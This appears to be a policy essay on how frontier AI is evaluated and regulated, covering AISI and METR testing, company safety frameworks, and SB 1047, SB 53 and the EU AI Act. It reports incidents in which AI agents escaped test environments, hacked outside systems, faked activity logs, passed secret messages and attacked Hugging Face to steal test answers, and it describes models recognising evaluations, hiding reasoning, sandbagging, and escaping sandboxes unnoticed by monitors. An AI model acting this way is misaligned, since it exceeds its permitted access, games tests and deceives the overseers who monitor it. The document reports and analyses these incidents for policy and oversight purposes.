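In November 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own. The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency Clark had suggested five years earlier. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, and in June of that year the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

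The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. It studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology had gone well beyond PhD level, according to a summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

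AISI also measured how well companies' safeguards worked by timing how long its own experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round a model's safety rules on many subjects. The time they needed rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Officials can compare companies by the hours of expert effort required, although this figure depends on how good the experts are.

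AISI provides evidence and does not make rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It hoped to work with them on good practice that might later become formal technical standards.

Testing can itself be dangerous, as Shevlane and colleagues had warned. A realistic hacking test may need internet access, because real attackers have it. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with such access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its tests involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*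 (2026).

In four other incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth after noticing that its search had missed some. It then searched a broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A law that requires realistic tests may therefore also need rules for containing them.

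### Measuring ability in hours

Most benchmark scores are hard to interpret outside the field. In March 2025 METR proposed a measure that a legislator could understand, the time horizon. METR's researchers gave about 170 tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and recorded how long they took. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models tend to succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and to fail at those that take days, and a simple curve describes the decline:

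chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, and a 20 percent chance on one that takes four hours.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that take human experts that long. METR also found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Unlike an exam, the measure has no maximum score, but it does have limits. A model that fails half the time is unreliable, and METR's tasks had clear instructions and could mostly be scored by a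 program, unlike much real work.

METR began to run out of tasks within a year. In February 2026 it first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. Extrapolating the seven-month trend would have given less than three hours. The following month METR (2026) used its time-horizon estimates for this and three earlier Claude models when it reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk of sabotage by its models.

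In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended project, focus on the wrong measures of success. These observations are useful, but they are a reviewer's judgement rather than a number that a law could refer to.

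By September METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and the company's scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran only a few tests itself, during ten business days of access.

A legal threshold set in hours would now be very hard to apply to the best models. To tell whether a model's horizon is above 200 hours, testers would need many tasks of about that length. Timing each one would take a skilled person about five working weeks, and the testers would have to keep the solutions off the internet so that models could not learn them in training.

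### What the laws require

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand access to models.

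The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects companies to test such models. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They accept that their methods will often need to be "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

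The code also requires testers to try as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as the people who might realistically misuse it, and to guard against the model deceiving them. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the available methods, which include better prompts, more computation per answer and further training. Some companies also report whether a model succeeds at least once in five tries, which is relevant because an attacker can usually try more than once. If a model has a 20 percent chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

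Signatories must also bring in qualified, independent evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions, which apply when a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or when a company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should have adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the code does not specify how much access is adequate for each kind of test, and an evaluator with too little may miss a dangerous ability.

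California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and then to report the results for each new model, but it does not directly order any particular evaluation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It also lists certain routes to that harm, such as a model giving "expert-level assistance" with making a biological weapon. An evaluator could build a test around that phrase, as Anthropic's trial did with a similar idea, but would have to decide which experts to compare the model with.

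| Question | AI Act, Article 55 | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which tests? | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | The company chooses, but must cover four named risks | The company chooses, for catastrophic risks |
| What score is too high? | Not specified | The company sets its own levels of acceptable risk | The company sets its own thresholds |
| Who runs them? | The developer is responsible | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part |

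Legislators had a good reason not to name a test. If the AI Act had required a benchmark from 2023, the best models would probably have reached the top score before the duty began. The Act instead uses the phrase "state of the art", so the duty changes as testing improves. But the Commission must be able to show what the state of the art was when a company did its tests, and the company may know more about that than the Commission.

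For some risks, there may be no adequate evaluation method. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or has just taught them to do well on the tests. Until someone can tell the difference, a company could fully carry out the required evaluation and still not know whether its model is safe.

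### Models that recognise a test

Shevlane and colleagues compared this danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A model could similarly change its behaviour when it recognises that it is being evaluated, even if its developer did not intend this. It might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2023 this was mostly a worry about future models.

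In December 2026, the British institute AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* provided evidence that recognition of evaluations, at least, had become common. In 96 percent of runs of a pre-release alignment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

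The 96 percent figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 faked its good behaviour in nearly every test, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. It may also wonder this during real work, which would mean it can't reliably tell tests from real work. To find out how much the awareness matters, testers would have to compare how the model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. If a model almost always suspects a test, they have very few cases where it doesn't to use in the comparison.

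Testers have often tried to settle such doubts by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A model with this ability could also plan something without writing it down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified subjects out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

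AISI also asked models to try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The version AISI tested lacked its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts.

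*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the post, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Developers are aware of the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists as a limitation the possibility that its models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

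Testers would face a statistical problem even if a model never noticed it was being tested. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what a 97 percent pass rate on a safety benchmark shows when nobody knows how often the model would fail under slightly different conditions. More runs help only up to a point. If a model passes 1,000 runs without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. That would allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and the estimate assumes that real use resembles the test.

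### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also begun to review how companies interpret their own evidence. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's most critical reviews have been of Anthropic's risk reports.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their tendency to pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, as their best guess. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to the safeguards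 or the training. If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models improve. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. That counts in the company's favour, though a regulator could hardly depend on reviews that the company under review can block or edit.

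In November METR examined Anthropic's claims about AI that speeds up AI research, this time with much more access, including to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. So even with extensive evidence and a written threshold, Anthropic and METR could not be sure whether the models had crossed it.

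The public has less evidence to judge by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outside readers can't check how it reached those conclusions.

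### The case for imperfect tests

Imperfect evaluations can still be useful in law, because they can give a regulator far more evidence than the MPs and senators of 2016 had. If a model completes a dangerous task under supervision, it has the ability, whatever the weaknesses of the test. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have held back. Evaluations are therefore better at justifying precautions than at proving that a model needs none. When its biology trial gave an inconclusive result, Anthropic took the safer course and strengthened its protections.

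Shevlane and colleagues similarly wrote that model evaluation is "not a panacea" and will miss some extreme risks, but that governments can't manage such risks without it. They also warned that people may trust the results too much and release a dangerous model that has passed. That danger would be greatest under a law that treated a pass as permission to release, which neither the AI Act nor SB 53 does.

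METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows how much an extra test can matter. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of its staff, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) thought the survey showed very little and that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion in May because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluation results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

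## Company safety frameworks and the laws that require them

An evaluation is of little use unless someone has decided in advance what to do about a bad result. In 2023 AI companies began making these decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards required for particular capabilities. California now requires the largest developers to have a framework, New York will from January 2027, and companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to write one.

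### The conditional promise

In the early frameworks, companies promised that if a model reached a specified capability, they would put a specified safeguard in place, usually before releasing the model and, for the worst dangers, before training it any further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

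That version was in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| If a model can... | Anthropic must first have... |
| --- | --- |
| Do none of the things below | Level 2: training to refuse harmful requests, and basic security |
| Significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make and use a biological or similar weapon | Level 3: safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security against most thieves |
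| Do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic | Level 3 security, and a written case that the risk from the model's own aims is under control |
| Substantially help a moderately funded state weapons programme, or dramatically speed up AI research | Level 4 or higher, which Anthropic had not yet fully defined |

Because Anthropic could not rule out the danger in the second row for Opus 4, it applied level 3. It added programs that screened conversations for weapons-related questions and answers, and more than 100 security measures to protect the model's parameters from theft. One of these measures limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the parameters. If the parameters filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second (both figures are invented), a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, and the company might notice in that time.

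A conditional promise lets people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does. Such promises were also meant to speed up safety work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, calls them a "forcing function". A company that can't train its next model without a certain safeguard has a strong commercial reason to build it.

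But the company decides for itself where to set X, whether a model has reached it, and whether Y is good enough. It can also change the promise.

### How companies made the promise and then loosened it

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a Preparedness Framework that rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower once its safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

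Four days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The governments left the companies to choose the thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. About a dozen companies had published a framework by the end of 2025.

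By then some companies had loosened their terms. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind also wrote that the value of some of its safeguards would depend on other companies adopting them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, no longer required level 3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

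Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026). It separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its unconditional promise to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. It explained that evaluations seldom gave a clear answer, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet the highest security levels alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, is built mainly around a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. The safety levels are now in one appendix, and commitments related to competitors are in another.

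In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the rewrite's extra transparency but noted that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments that a company would not keep, but it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The risk reports have had some value, since METR could not have published its critical reviews without them. But the conditional promise was the part of a framework that most resembled a rule, and Anthropic, the first company to adopt it, has now weakened it because of competition.

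### SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made the conditional promise a legal duty. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. Before training started, developers would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety and security protocol. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

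The bill let each developer write its own protocol, but the protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable. A court would have had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

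Some violations carried a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. These fines applied only if the violation caused actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one.

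OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it and called the dangers "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill but disagreed with them about the dangers, writing that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted". In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science" that could adapt as the technology changed.

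Newsom was right that there was little evidence about the likelihood of a catastrophe. But the bill would have produced some, because it required developers to test their models and record the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It also required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year, so a lack of techniques alone does not easily explain the veto.

### The expert report and SB 53

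After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. It was co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had created ImageNet and testified to Congress in 2018. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify", in which companies would manage the risks and disclose how, and others would check what they said. The report favoured transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, without arguing for or against any particular bill.

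Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, at first mainly to protect whistleblowers. He expanded it after the experts reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. Anthropic supported the bill. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

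The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives these answers to the five questions:

| Question | SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
| Whom does it cover? | Developers above a compute threshold; most duties fall on those that also have high revenue |
| What must they do? | Large developers: publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers: publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk |
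| How can anyone tell? | Compare the company's conduct with its published framework; listen to whistleblowers |
| Who checks? | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; only the attorney general can sue for penalties |
| What happens to those who fail? | Large developers: up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The statute thus requires a conditional promise but lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards. A company that then breaks its own framework violates state law. It can still change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

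SB 53 is weakest on the third question. It omits SB 1047's yearly audit and its requirement that an outsider be able to tell whether the company followed its protocol. Much therefore depends on employees reporting problems. The act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the investigation. The act's own protections don't cover contractors or staff in other jobs, although general California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law.

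SB 53 has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and both rely on a safety plan that the company writes. In the year between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, methods for measuring AI changed much less than the bill did. Wiener dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement, and the governor signed the bill without them.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

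New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amend it, and it now mostly follows SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeated violations. It is also setting up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom recommended SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

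By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and leaves the details to a code of practice. Experts wrote the code in about ten months, with comments from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners, and finished two months late. Under its safety chapter, a company that signs divides each major risk into tiers, mostly defined by what a model can do, and says what safeguards each tier needs. At least one tier must be beyond any that the company's models have reached, so that the company has to plan ahead. It must not go ahead with a model until the risks are acceptable.

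This is the same conditional promise, except that a signatory must give its framework to the AI Office, which may find it inadequate. Under the AI Act, the Commission can then require better safeguards or order the company to withdraw a model from the market. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can punish a company for breaking its framework or for failing to publish one that covers the required subjects, but cannot demand a stricter one.

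### Reporting incidents

A duty to report accidents is one of the easiest rules to write, as the drone rule showed, but for AI it is hard to decide what counts as an incident.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | An event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm, through a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its parameters, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use to cause such a harm | 72 hours |
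| SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | 72 hours |
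| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm |

SB 1047 would have required developers to report near misses, in which controls fail but nobody gets hurt. These reports would be especially useful for AI because the worst accidents have not happened yet. Under SB 53, three of the four categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Only the category on deception covers events that do no harm.

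### The Hugging Face hack

An incident involving OpenAI's agents tested these definitions in the summer of 2026. According to Mission Local, the agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test when they exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, to steal the answers to the test.

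OpenAI disclosed the hack in July. At a hearing in the state Assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is plainly correct for three of the categories, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The category on deception is a closer case, because agents that fake their own logs are arguably deceiving their developer to get round its monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation was designed to test hacking. The answer would then depend on whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute gives no test for that.

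Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress when he said so, but the bill's text supports him fairly well, because agents acted without a user's request and technical controls failed. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, but only if it accepted that the incident made a critical harm demonstrably more likely.

The public learned about the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

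Nobody outside the state government can say how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". No penalty under the act had become public by early December 2026.

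Older laws may be more useful in this case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack. A non-profit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026); OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The same site, citing Axios, reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban on breaking into other people's computers doesn't require anyone to define a frontier model or a catastrophic risk, though a court may have to decide whether a company is responsible for a break-in it did not order.

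In August, OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Critics can fairly object that these laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their own rules. Legislators have specified who must have a framework, what subjects it covers and when a report is due, but not how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards are enough. Those were also the hardest questions in 2016.

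SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises to keep a model offline until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards for 100 hours can be fined if it releases the model after 90. A promise only to consider appropriate safeguards seems almost impossible to break.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A court settling the dispute would have to interpret OpenAI's own framework, which the company can revise.

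A company can also keep its more ambitious promises from becoming legally binding by putting them in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate, as voluntary. Critics objected when it weakened the policy in 2026, but the change probably did not give the attorney general grounds to act.

Supporters of SB 53 reply that legislators should not fix rules about things that nobody yet understands. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma much like David Collingridge's. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, while relying for now on the companies, which have much of the expertise. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves more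 room for experiment than fixed technical requirements or approval before release.

Safeguards named in a statute would go out of date, as named tests would, and only a new law could replace them, while a company can change its framework in weeks. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

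But a company can change its framework for reasons unrelated to new knowledge. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival did without them, and Anthropic cited what it could not do alone. Companies can use the same flexibility that lets them improve their rules to weaken them under pressure from competitors. The reply therefore depends on the "verify" half of the slogan, which California has so far developed much less. Singer and his colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that the state needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Several people who worked on their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

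SB 1047 offered a partial solution. It would have let companies write their own rules but required those rules to be precise enough for an outsider to check. This would have stopped companies from using vague wording to escape their duties, and it required no new science, but it would not have settled how much risk was acceptable.

### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A separate regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints outside experts and opens proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission's AI Office had 140 staff earlier that year, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

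The Commission made its first requests for information by early September, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases were the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Claude models during misconfigured hacking tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests covered, among other subjects, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

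On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it might open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. It had not accused either company of breaking the law, and any fine is probably still some way off.

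The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't apply. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it would be a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an escape is not a planned trial.

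An anonymous Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but not where the Act grants it. The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, because under the Act these risks may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. It can therefore reasonably ask whether a company that sells a model in the EU properly assessed the danger of the model escaping during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so.

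That argument is strong for a model that was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, and fairly strong for one that the company released later. It is weak for a model that left the laboratory only by escaping, where Scannell's reading fits the text better. The people who wrote the exemption wanted to protect research that would affect nobody outside the laboratory until a product was ready. As Scannell said, they did not foresee agents that escape during tests.

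## What witnesses and legislators have proposed since 2023

In July 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Stuart Russell proposed a rule for such cases to a US Senate subcommittee. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called for a kill switch that developers would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He and the five other witnesses who advised the subcommittee at two hearings that year all wanted binding duties for companies. None of the four lists of recommendations from 2016 had contained such duties.

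### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law held the first hearing on 16 May, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a new agency to license any project above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent auditors would then check each model against set safety thresholds.

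When asked which AI models should need a licence, Altman said training compute would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to define. He didn't suggest a figure. Five months later, the Biden administration set the threshold for its reporting rule at 10²⁶ operations.

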